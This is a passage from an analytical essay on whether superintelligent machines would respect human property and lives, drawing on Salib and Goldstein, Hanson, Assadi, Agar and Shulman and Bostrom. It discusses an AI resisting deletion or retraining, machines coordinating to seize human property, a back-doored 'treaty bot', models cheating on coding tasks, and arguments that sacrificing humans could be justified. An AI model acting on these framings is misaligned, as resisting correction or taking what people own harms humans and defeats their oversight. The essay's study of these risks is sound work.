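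Under current law, an AI system is its maker's property. A company that finds a model pursuing its own goals has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the model then has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Shutting the AI down counts as an attack by the humans.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
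| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so they end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to delete it. A contract not to fight would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

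A law that only protected AI systems from deletion would not stop humans from exploiting them. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game with such a law, humans get 3,500 by making the AI work for them and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The AI obeys because it gets 1,500 by working and 1,000 by rebelling. If the two sides swap places, this is a fair model of what Agar fears. The machines exploit us because they gain more than they would by leaving us alone, and we put up with it because rebelling would leave us worse off.

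Even that uneasy peace depends on the exact numbers. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans will prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if they get more than 3,000. Together they need more than 4,000, so the arrangement would fail if attacking an unresisting opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000.

Contracts do better because trade creates new value for both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by destroying the other.

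This total counts a gain in the distant future as fully as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only for very patient traders. If each trade is worth 3 when it happens, and gains are discounted by a factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, the endless series is worth 300, so no number of trades could be worth 5,000.

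The requirement is less extreme than it looks if the two sides trade every day, because a daily δ of 0.9994 is about 0.80 over a year. Larger trades would lower the required δ further. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, and expect many billions of agreements. The choice therefore depends on how much a year's trade is worth compared with everything the winner of a war could seize. If a machine could win with few losses and then do our part of the work itself, trade would have to be worth a great deal to be the better option.

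Trade also doesn't remove the danger that each side will attack because it expects the other to. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can make people more peaceful, but none of these people could replace a lost trading partner by copying themselves, as a superintelligent machine might.

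Their case for letting AI systems sue uses the Portuguese Inquisition as an example of what happens to traders without legal protection. The Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they owned, and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese because they could not collect a debt from someone in an Inquisition prison. Portugal lost far more than the Inquisition gained, but the Inquisition did not bear most of the loss. Olson's argument suggests that a single machine that ruled everyone would bear the whole loss if people stopped producing, whereas one of many machines might rob people and leave the other machines with most of the damage.

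Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a more basic limit to their proposal. An AI may trade with humans for land, chips and other human-owned resources, but only until it has bought the ones it wants. After that, peace depends on human work still being worth something to the AI. They suggest in a note that people might prolong this trade in resources by rigging valuable ones to self-destruct if an AI took over. They also think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable long after machines surpass us, though it does not guarantee a living wage. Meanwhile, each trade that gives an AI more computing power may bring it closer to no longer having to fear us.

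### Why we don't trade with ants

People who doubt that superintelligent machines would trade with us often say that we do not trade with ants. The researcher Katja Grace (2023) replies that this is not because ants are weak or useless. Ants could clean pipes, chase pests off crops and carry glue into cracks we cannot reach, and we could not force them to do most of this work.

Ants would also be cheap to hire. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She guesses we might have to pay $5 to tempt them away from foraging. For that, they could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

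We do not hire ants because we cannot tell them what we want or offer them anything in return, and an ant may not remember a deal for five minutes. Even a very simple message, such as telling the ants in a kitchen that they can have a plate of honey in the garden if they leave, would benefit both sides. Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails on the most important point, because machines will be able to talk to us.

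Grace is right that a large difference in power does not by itself make trade pointless. But the ants in her example are worth hiring because they can do things we cannot and cost almost nothing to feed. She accepts that machines may eventually do everything people can, and even suggests they might go on trading with ants for longer than with us. Once machines can do everything we can, people may cost more to feed than their work is worth.

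Even if a machine had no use for Ruth's work, she would still benefit from being able to talk to it. The machine could pay her to leave the orchard instead of removing her by force, and both would gain. But it would offer no more than the eviction would cost, however much the orchard was worth.

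## Would machines respect human property to keep order among themselves?

If other machines own property too, seeing an owner like Ruth lose everything may alarm them, which would be a reason not to evict her. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who argue AIs would seize human property usually imagine one powerful AI dealing with one person, and then assume that many AIs would treat many people the same way.

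### Hanson's argument

In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would stop uploads from defaulting on their loans and seizing everyone else's capital. He compared this to asking why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight, an example much like the one Bostrom later used. He answered partly that short people have tall friends. He also thought they would worry that blond people might be killed next week, and that nobody could tell where the killing would end.

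Machines that trade with one another need contracts, property and a way to settle disputes. They will start out in a human economy, so they will probably use human courts and land registries, and by the time they outgrow us their wealth will depend on the same institutions as ours. If a coalition of machines took all human property, every other machine would learn that a majority can take everything from a minority. Each would have to spend more on guarding what it owned and would have less reason to invest. Machines might therefore leave human property alone to keep their own secure.

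*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how machines could respect human property without any kindness toward humans. It treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority in secret, and the people he approaches risk punishment if they fail to report him. Even if the plot succeeds, the winners are left in a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities, so many of them should expect to be victims later.

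In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson responded to a workshop he had attended, where most of two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He argued that people forced to emigrate would look for a country where they could earn a living and did not have to fear thieves, rather than choose one by its answers to a survey of values. Once robots are vastly more capable than us, he wrote, we will be more like people choosing a country to retire in, who no longer need anyone to value their skills but still need their savings to be safe.

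In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of uploads, Hanson again compares biological humans to retired people. They own a lot and produce little, yet workers hardly ever band together to rob them. But workers love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners vote. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that compassion could explain the safety of the elderly equally well as law. It suggests looking instead at people the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its author guesses that they fare badly, but much better than they would without law.

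### What ownership would be worth

If the law did protect everyone's property, a person's prospects would depend mostly on what she owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless redistribution or a shock such as a major war interrupts it. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. Extra hammers are worth little without workers to use them, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages. That could change if robots can do the work instead.

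The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can swap labour for capital. If capital becomes 10 per cent more plentiful relative to labour, its return falls relative to wages by about 10/σ per cent. When σ is 2, that fall is only 5 per cent, so capital owners receive a larger share of income. Their share shrinks when σ is below 1, because the return then falls by more than 10 per cent. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of σ are well below 1, but he finds it plausible that robots will make substitution easy. Trammell and Patel expect robot owners' share of income to approach 100 per cent.

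Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold. Someone who owned a ten-billionth of it and kept that share would be a thousand times richer. Her neighbour, who owned nothing and still earned $40,000 a year, would have a thousandth of his former share of total income, and his wage might well fall too.

Keeping a constant share takes some restraint. Let *r* be the yearly return on investments, *g* the growth rate of the economy, and *c* the fraction of her wealth that an owner spends each year. Her wealth grows at about *r* − *c*, so her share stays constant only if

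*c* = *r* − *g*.

If *r* is 20 per cent and *g* is 18 per cent, she can spend 2 per cent of her wealth a year without her share shrinking. If she spends 5 per cent, she will be about a thousand times richer after 50 years, but her share will have fallen to little more than a quarter of what it was, and machines that spent less will own the rest.

The lost share would matter mainly if she wanted things that robots could not make in any quantity, such as land. If rents rise by 18 per cent a year along with the economy, and her wealth rises by 15 per cent, she can afford less land every year. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson lists being outbid by the rich among the fears that remain even in peacetime. Ruth would be safe from this as long as she kept her orchard, but a tenant would not.

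Many people own almost nothing. Hanson advised them to trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds before wages fell, and thought politicians could tax uploads to compensate anyone who still lost out. Hughes doubted that most people would trust such a scheme. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he called for a guaranteed basic income and credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with a similar idea. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec proposed taxing automated companies to pay for public pensions, and gradually lowering the retirement age until everybody qualified.

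Paying $50,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $400 trillion, almost four times what the whole world now produces. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a tax of less than 4 per cent would cover it, and the rate would keep falling with further growth, so cost is not the main obstacle. But someone living on these payments would need a government that keeps deciding to collect the tax and pay her, whereas a shareholder needs only courts that keep enforcing her title.

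### Who would fear being next?

Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, gives the fullest recent version of Hanson's argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He proposes letting AI systems with stable goals earn wages and own property. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's similar proposal, his does not rely on machines wanting to trade for human labour, because he expects people to live entirely on rents and dividends.

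Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make everyone else's property insecure. As evidence of the damage insecure property does, he cites Russia after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, though a civil war was also under way.

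The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that property rights are valuable because those who do useful work need them. If humans produced nothing, machines could rob them without losing any output, and a machine that was still useful could conclude that only useless owners were at risk. Assadi answered that every machine might eventually become useless. If AI keeps improving, today's best model will one day be obsolete and living on its savings, as the humans would be, so it would not want a rule that useless owners lose everything.

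How much risk would it take to deter a seizure? Let *h* be the share of all property that humans own. If machines seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every machine's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). Let *q* be the extra chance that a machine will later lose everything because of the precedent. Ignoring the cost of the seizure itself, a machine that maximises its expected wealth gains if

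(1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) > 1,

which simplifies to *q* < *h*. If humans own half of everything, the precedent has to add more than a 50 per cent risk to deter the machines. If humans own 1 per cent, a little over 1 per cent is enough.

Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for a small, marginal group of human owners than for a rich one. It is weakest when machines are strong enough to take human property but humans still own most wealth.

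Assadi also considered that machines might avoid obsolescence through constant upgrades, and asked why people could not be upgraded too. Filan replied that an AI is probably easier to upgrade than a human, and Assadi pointed out that a digital emulation of a human should be as easy to modify as an AI. That may help people who upload, but biological humans have refused that upgrade. A machine that expected upgrades to keep it useful forever would have no reason to think it would end up like them.

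### Laws that single out a group

In 1705 Virginia's legislature ordered church officers to seize the horses, cattle and hogs that enslaved people owned, and to sell them for the benefit of the parish poor. White Virginians did not conclude that their own livestock might be seized next. Slavery remained legal there until the 1860s, and throughout that time courts kept order among white people by enforcing their land titles and contracts, including contracts for the sale of human beings.

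*Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers an explanation. An obvious dividing line leads everybody to expect the majority to side with the conspirators, who then do not need to recruit that majority in secret. The winners can also feel confident that the robbery will stop at that line. In the terms used above, a clear line can keep *q* close to zero even when *h* is large.

The dispossession of Native Americans fits this pattern. Assadi argues that it was not even in the settlers' interest. Thomas Jefferson's policy had been to persuade tribes to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and could sell the rest. Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other tribes and sent them to Oklahoma. Other tribes then had much less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars longer and costlier. But the removals taught other Native Americans,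 not white settlers, to fear for their property, and settlers went on buying and selling land, including land taken from the Cherokees.

Assadi finds a clearer case of profitable and total expropriation in Tasmania, where British colonists killed much of the native population in a short war and removed the survivors. He thinks most conquests did not go that far. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything. He concludes that the danger is greatest if a separate and much more powerful society of machines suddenly meets ours, and smallest if machines and people have been mixed together in the same organisations for years.

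The line between people who are protected and people who are not can also move. Assadi recalls that the pastor Martin Niemöller supported Hitler at first, and turned against him when the regime began to persecute Christians of Jewish descent in his own congregation. A machine that studied this history might well hesitate, but it would also find more than one long period in which the line stayed in place and the protected group grew rich.

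The difference between brains and computers would separate humans from machines as clearly as any line in history. Hanson wanted uploads to live, work and borrow alongside everyone else, and thought it unwise to treat them as property or banish them to space. The LessWrong post likewise warns against separate laws for humans and machines. Present law already separates them, since it lets people own AI systems.

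### The argument over owning galaxies

Trammell and Patel predicted that the descendants of the most patient AI investors might own galaxies. Critics replied that they had assumed someone would still enforce the title deeds. *Dos Capital*, a response published the same week, quotes several of these critics, including Yudkowsky, who compared a human legal claim on a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. *Dos Capital* adds that machines with property rights might agree to respect each other's property and take ours, especially if people who had lost power still held much of the wealth.

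*On owning galaxies*, another forum post, compares human shareholders to the Aztecs, who had gold but could not stop the Spanish from taking it. It accepts that machines might recognise each other's property to avoid war, but sees no reason for them to include humans, just as humans ignore dogs' territorial markings when drawing up deeds.

This objection is strong if machines invent their own institutions, but weaker if they inherit ours, because they would then have to agree on a new rule that excluded humans. Assadi expects even very intelligent machines to find such agreements difficult. They may hide their strength from one another, and they face the same commitment problem as states. Sharing their code might not help much, since neural networks are hard to interpret. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces a bargain, but one party might hide a back door in it.

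He compares humans among machines to a man selling ice cream on a beach, whom Amazon does not rob even though it is far better organised. The comparison leaves out the state, which is stronger than both. Machines could also exclude humans from property rights without solving every coordination problem. They would only need to agree on that one exclusion, and the difference between brains and computers gives them an easy way to define it.

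A commenter on *On owning galaxies* argued that the survival of property is one of several possibilities. AI companies now train models to follow written specifications, which tell them to serve users and obey the law. If that training still worked on a superintelligence, the machine would have no mandate to redistribute the world's wealth, and the rich people and politicians in charge would have little reason to ask it to. Others replied that today's models already break their specifications by cheating on programming tasks. The commenter's scenario relies on machines respecting property because of how people trained them, while Hanson's argument is supposed to hold even if that training fails.

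His argument doesn't apply if one machine is stronger than everyone else combined, because such a machine has no equals to alarm. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in software, which could produce such a machine, at 5 to 10 per cent. Whether this happens depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is more than one and slows if it is less. Assadi calls the existing estimates of this number extremely noisy, and thinks progress would slow without new chips and outside data. A handful of dominant machines would be dangerous too, because a few machines could keep a conspiracy secret more easily than millions could.

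### When voters can copy themselves

A democracy could protect biological humans as long as they were most of the voters. If an upload and all its copies each made one copy a month, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 months. If each had a vote, they could abolish Moravec's pension at the next election.

Uploads might even have a fair complaint against a tax to support biological humans. Hanson expects competition among copies to push their wages down towards the cost of running them. If each copy is counted separately, the tax would then take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich. When Hughes called for redistribution, Hanson asked him whom he wanted to take from and whom to give to, since a copy might be poor while its family of copies was enormously wealthy.

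Giving each family a single vote, as the earlier reading group considered, would remove the reward for copying, but someone would have to decide which minds belonged to the same family. Hanson expects uploads that copy themselves at many times to produce a "zoo" of minds with varying similarity, and a built AI can have any number of modified versions. Denying machines the vote would be simpler, but it would give them a grievance and create the legal division between humans and machines that makes a seizure easier to organise. A constitutional guarantee of human property would help only if copies could not outvote humans on amendments to it.

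### Would uploads take our side?

Uploads could blur the line between humans and machines. Unlike a built AI, an upload might have a sister who had declined to upload, and remember growing up with her. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, because nobody could then be sure where the robbing would stop. An upload in particular might worry that machines willing to rob humans would next rob minds copied from human brains.

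The protection might not reach many people if, as Hanson expects, employers mostly copy a few dozen individuals. Copies of the same person would share the same friends and relatives. If 50 people supplied nearly all the uploads, and each had 100 close friends and relatives, only about 5,000 biological humans would have a personal connection to the new population.

Speed would strain those connections as well. Hanson describes tiny uploads that think about 260 times faster than we do. If a sister took a minute to answer one of them, the wait would feel like more than four hours. He also expects competition to favour uploads that stop spending on anything that doesn't make them more productive. Money sent to slow relatives would be an obvious expense to cut.

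Some uploads might even be rivals of the people they were copied from. DigiDave, an upload of BioDave, remembers buying BioDave's house and might gladly support a law that gave DigiDave the house.

Uploads are therefore more promising allies than AIs whose makers failed to give them any concern for people. This holds mainly while there are still many separate individuals among the uploads, and while they live at roughly our speed and have some power of their own. If superintelligent AI comes first, as seems likely, uploads may arrive too late to have much influence on its laws.

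### Losing influence without a seizure

People could keep all their property and still lose control of their society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because they needed people. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies make coffee because coffee drinkers can pay for it, and most coffee drinkers can pay because they work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

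If AI replaces people in these roles, they can lose influence without anyone plotting against them. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that don't, and governments automate to keep up with their rivals. In the milder outcome, people get richer while their influence shrinks. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy, and markets stop supplying things that only humans need. The company that made Ruth's heart drug might close that production line without breaking any law. AI systems might also write and interpret the laws, until Ruth had to ask a machine to understand her own property rights.

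Moravec's tax could add to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Today people fund the state through taxes, so the state needs them to be productive. Under Moravec's plan, people would depend on the state for their income while it got nothing from them. Broad ownership of shares would avoid some of this dependence, but the same state would have to enforce the shareholders' claims.

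Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account portrays people as too passive. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the conflict and resistance that great changes have usually provoked. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that ruins a sound bank, and the expectation of superintelligence might likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any superintelligence exists.

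Jedlička is probably right that people would not quietly accept becoming irrelevant, and their resistance could change who owns the machines and what the law requires of them. But Kulveit and colleagues can answer that strikes, votes and mutinies work only while somebody needs the people taking part. Resistance would have to succeed early, because a general strike would not stop anything in a country where robots already ran the factories and the police.

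## Could machines have moral reasons to sacrifice humans?

People who could no longer protect themselves by striking or voting would have to rely on the machines' consciences. Even if the machines had consciences, they might find moral reasons to sacrifice biological humans. They might conclude that they matter more than humans do, that the food and energy humans use would do more good elsewhere, or that everyone would be better off as software.

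If a machine correctly concluded that it was morally justified in sacrificing someone, the sacrifice would not be exploitation, because exploitation means taking unfair advantage. The person would suffer a real loss, but she would have no right to be spared it. If the conclusion were mistaken, the machine would wrong her, but it would exploit her only if it also gained from the sacrifice.

### Is any moral status higher than a person's?

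Moral status is how much a being counts, morally, for its own sake. Most people think a rock does not count at all, a sheep counts for something and a person counts for more. In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that anything could count for more than a person. He favours a view, derived from Kant, that a person is a being that can act on reasons and answer to others for what it does. Buchanan treats this capacity as a threshold, like the edge of Rawls's circle, so a superintelligent machine would be Ruth's equal however well it reasoned.

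Buchanan finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing as long as nobody can say what the threshold for it would be. He does not claim to have ruled it out, however, and warns that being unable to imagine such a status does not make the idea incoherent.

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2013), Agar argues that there could well be "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. He explains how this is possible by analogy with a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students within a class vary in ability, but only a large improvement moves them up. All human reasoning might fall within the intermediate class, which would explain why people have equal moral status and leave room for beings with a higher one.

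If it is already wrong to kill an innocent person for the benefit of others, it is also hard to see what further protection a post-person could have. Agar borrows an answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks people's protection against being killed is very strong but not absolute. It might be right to sacrifice a few nuclear workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If saving 10,000 people would justify killing one innocent person, killing a post-person might be justified only if it saved a million.

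Agar thinks we cannot describe the higher threshold because we are below it. Somebody who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic, can reproduce the main steps of its proof. Similarly, anybody who understood how a post-person reasons could do some of that reasoning, however clumsily, and would already be a post-person. We should therefore expect to be unable to describe a higher status whether or not one exists.

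His positive argument is inductive. We know of three levels of status, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons, and the ability to reason about what to do has no obvious upper limit. He says it would be surprising if there were no further level anywhere in that range. He compares this to the search for intelligent life on other planets, which has only one known case to generalize from, while he has three.

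Three cases are still very few, and they may not support the conclusion. Each step up in Agar's series adds a new kind of capacity. Animals can feel, which rocks cannot, and persons can also give and demand reasons. A machine that was much better at giving reasons would have more of a capacity we already have, and Agar's examples do not show that having more of the same capacity ever raises a being's status.

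Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, suggests some new capacities that might give a being higher moral status than ours. Some utilitarians distinguish people from many animals because people want to go on living. A being that was telepathic, lived for hundreds of centuries or felt pleasures we cannot imagine might likewise have interests that we lack, and so count for more. Sparrow thinks Buchanan's own view could also rank other beings above us, because what we accept as reasoning depends on our way of life. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might think of us as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason.

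Agar also says that we should defer to more intelligent beings about moral status if they are sincere. He compares this to accepting mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals 1, even though the equation still seems absurd to him. David Wasserman, a philosopher who replied to Agar in the journal, doubted that experts can settle moral questions in this way. Mathematicians also gain nothing from the value of 0.999…, whereas a machine that decided it outranked Ruth would stand to gain from its judgment. Sincerity does little to prevent such bias, since plenty of slave owners sincerely believed in their own superiority.

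Michael Hauskeller, another respondent, thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem to matter. A rock has no moral status because it cannot feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt it. If he is right, a machine that claimed a higher status would still have to explain which of its capacities made it acceptable to harm Ruth, and why.

### What could a post-person do to us?

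Agar assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly, unlike the superior beings in science fiction, who often mistreat humans. Post-persons would recognise everyone's moral status and harm ordinary people only when morality allowed it. Agar thinks even this would be bad for ordinary people.

McMahan's reactor is what philosophers call a supreme emergency, in which killing a few people prevents a disaster. Agar adds "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit. We routinely sacrifice animals for food and medical research, but we do not sacrifice people, however much a lethal experiment might teach us. Agar fears that post-persons could use us as we use monkeys. We might be the best subjects for their medical experiments if they evolved from humans and had diseases of their own.

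Whether machines could have moral reasons to sacrifice humans depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice people for benefits. One explanation is that people can reason. Humans would still be able to reason after post-persons arrived, so they would still be protected. Another is that people have the highest moral status of anyone involved, in which case humans would lose their protection when post-persons arrived. Agar prefers the second explanation because, in the cases we know, beings of higher status seem to be allowed to use those of lower status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases.

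But these cases fit the first explanation just as well, because neither carrots nor monkeys can reason in Buchanan's sense. The second explanation also implies that if an experiment involved only monkeys, it would be wrong to kill a few of them to develop a vaccine for the rest, because they would have the highest status of anyone involved. Yet people who accept lethal experiments on monkeys for human benefit do not usually think such experiments are wrong when they benefit other monkeys instead.

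Sparrow gives another reason to distrust the evidence. People put human infants ahead of animals that have a better claim to be persons, which suggests that people care more about whether a creature is human than about its ability to reason. If so, our treatment of monkeys shows how a dominant group treats outsiders, rather than what a higher status entitles anyone to do. Sparrow thinks it matters more whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice us, justified or not, and he is pessimistic about that.

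A higher status might have milder effects. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* raises the possibility that, just as adults exclude children from politics, far more capable beings might be entitled to replace our politics with a system we could not understand. Ruth would survive under such a system but lose her influence.

Suppose a machine has a disorder in circuits modelled on the human brain, and performs a lethal experiment on Ruth to find a cure. If Agar is right about post-persons, this could be a justified sacrifice. He says she would have no complaint against the machine, only against the people who chose to create it. If Buchanan is right, the machine has exploited her, because it used its power over an equal for its own benefit. Of the moral arguments for harming biological humans, this one would justify the act closest to the exploitation Agar warned of in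 2011, because the stronger party keeps the benefit.

### Would creating post-persons be wrong?

Agar concludes that we should not create post-persons, or even risk creating them, because their needs would take priority over ours and we can prevent those needs from arising. He also doubts that post-persons would make up for the harm they did to us. Monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey with Parkinson's ahead of a human patient.

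Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that Agar has chosen the wrong comparison. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them, and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anybody. Douglas proposes a comparison with a world in which people treated animals only as morality allows. If morality requires generous compensation for any harm, animals in that world might be no worse off than if people had never existed.

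Douglas adds that even uncompensated harm might be worth causing. He imagines a god-like observer who can add people to a world containing only animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is far from clear that creating them would be wrong. The lives of post-persons might be better still. Persson (2013) similarly objects, in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, that Agar shows at most that post-persons would be bad for us, not that they would be bad overall.

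Other respondents thought Agar too gloomy. According to Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous*, Persson suggested that ordinary people might gain in the long run from living with wiser beings who could help them avoid catastrophe. Wasserman compared Agar to a reluctant parent who dwells on the worst that could happen. Hauskeller denied that post-persons' higher status would make it wrong to create them.

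Agar (2013), in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, answered a further challenge from Persson by saying that large benefits to enhanced people do not morally compensate for making victims of the unenhanced, who would be the worst off. Many people would agree, but if this principle is sound, it is hard to see why post-persons would be exempt from it. If they are not exempt, they could not sacrifice Ruth for a supreme opportunity, because she would be one of the worst off and the benefits would go to the enhanced. Agar could reply that the principle applies only among equals, but then he would need another reason to set aside the benefits to post-persons when we decide whether to create them.

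Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Agar. He thinks the greatest weakness in human morality is the gap between what we believe we should do and what we actually do. For example, somebody who takes the last seat on a bus ahead of a pregnant woman usually knows it is wrong. A post-person, as Rakić defines one, would always do what it believed was right. He expects such beings to spare us, because even we are reluctant to wipe out chimpanzees and dogs, and because they would owe us their existence. Like Agar, however, he does not rule out that they might sacrifice some people in emergencies or for great benefits.

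Rakić also claims to prove that if post-persons decided to destroy us, their decision would be morally better than our wish to survive. He argues that morally enhanced beings make better moral judgments than we do, and that post-persons are morally enhanced. The conclusion does not follow from his definition, because acting consistently on a belief does not make the belief true. A fanatic can act on his beliefs as consistently as a saint. If a machine were mistaken about what Ruth was owed, she might be saved only by its failure to act on its beliefs.

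Even if Douglas and Persson are correct that post-persons would be worth creating, a post-person might still have no right to experiment on Ruth, just as parents can be justified in having a child who later does something wrong.

### One human or a thousand digital minds

A machine could accept that Ruth is its equal and still decide against her because of the resources she needs. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from whatever it consumes than others lose. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build such beings.

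The simplest reason is that the same energy could support much more digital life than human life. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life for every month of human life. Among their other reasons is that designers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. Natural selection did little to favor such pleasures in humans, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could also create minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire for the universe to contain at least 14 stars.

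Suppose the resources that support Ruth could support a thousand digital minds instead. Let *q* be the probability that those minds are conscious, and let *w* be the value of a year of one such mind's life, with a year of Ruth's life counting as 1. A machine that simply maximises expected well-being should move the resources if

1,000 × *q* × *w* > 1.

If *q* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.5, the left-hand side is 400. With only a 1 per cent chance that the minds are conscious, the left-hand side is 5, so the machine still moves the resources. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to hand over everything and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful.

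*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates two ideas. One is that a single digital mind might outweigh a human because it gains much more from the same resources, and the other is that many minds might outweigh her through their number. In Ruth's case, no digital mind has a stronger claim than hers, so they outweigh her only if their claims are added together. The total might also be smaller than it appears. As Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, if the thousand minds were exact copies, it would not be obvious whether they were a thousand people or one person running a thousand times.

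Rejecting utilitarianism would protect some of what Ruth has, including her orchard. Under many moral theories, giving away your own property is generous rather than required, and nobody else may give it away for you. But these theories give less protection to people who depend on shared resources, such as someone who lives on a basic income paid for by taxing machines. If digital minds had an equal claim to those resources and could multiply quickly, an equal payment to everyone would fall below what a human needs to survive. If a government paid for equal benefits instead, the money for one more day of human life could keep a digital mind running for a year.

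Shulman and Bostrom ask whether putting humans first would be any better than a doctrine of racial supremacy. They cite the principle of "substrate non-discrimination", which holds that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or on chips. A fair rule could still limit the copying of digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict how many they made, or require parents to pay for them in advance, and the same rule could apply to digital minds without treating them as inferior.

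Giving Ruth's resources to a thousand other minds would not normally be exploitation, since the machine would keep nothing. The sacrifice would be justified under simple utilitarianism. If that theory were false, taking her orchard would be expropriation, and cutting off her basic income might be neglect. It would be closer to exploitation if a machine copied itself a thousand times to claim her share.

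### How small a share would be enough?

Shulman and Bostrom do not want humanity to perish, and they think people and digital minds could both do very well. They compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They say the third is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, for someone who wants the greatest total well-being. For an ordinary human, they say, it may be at least 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

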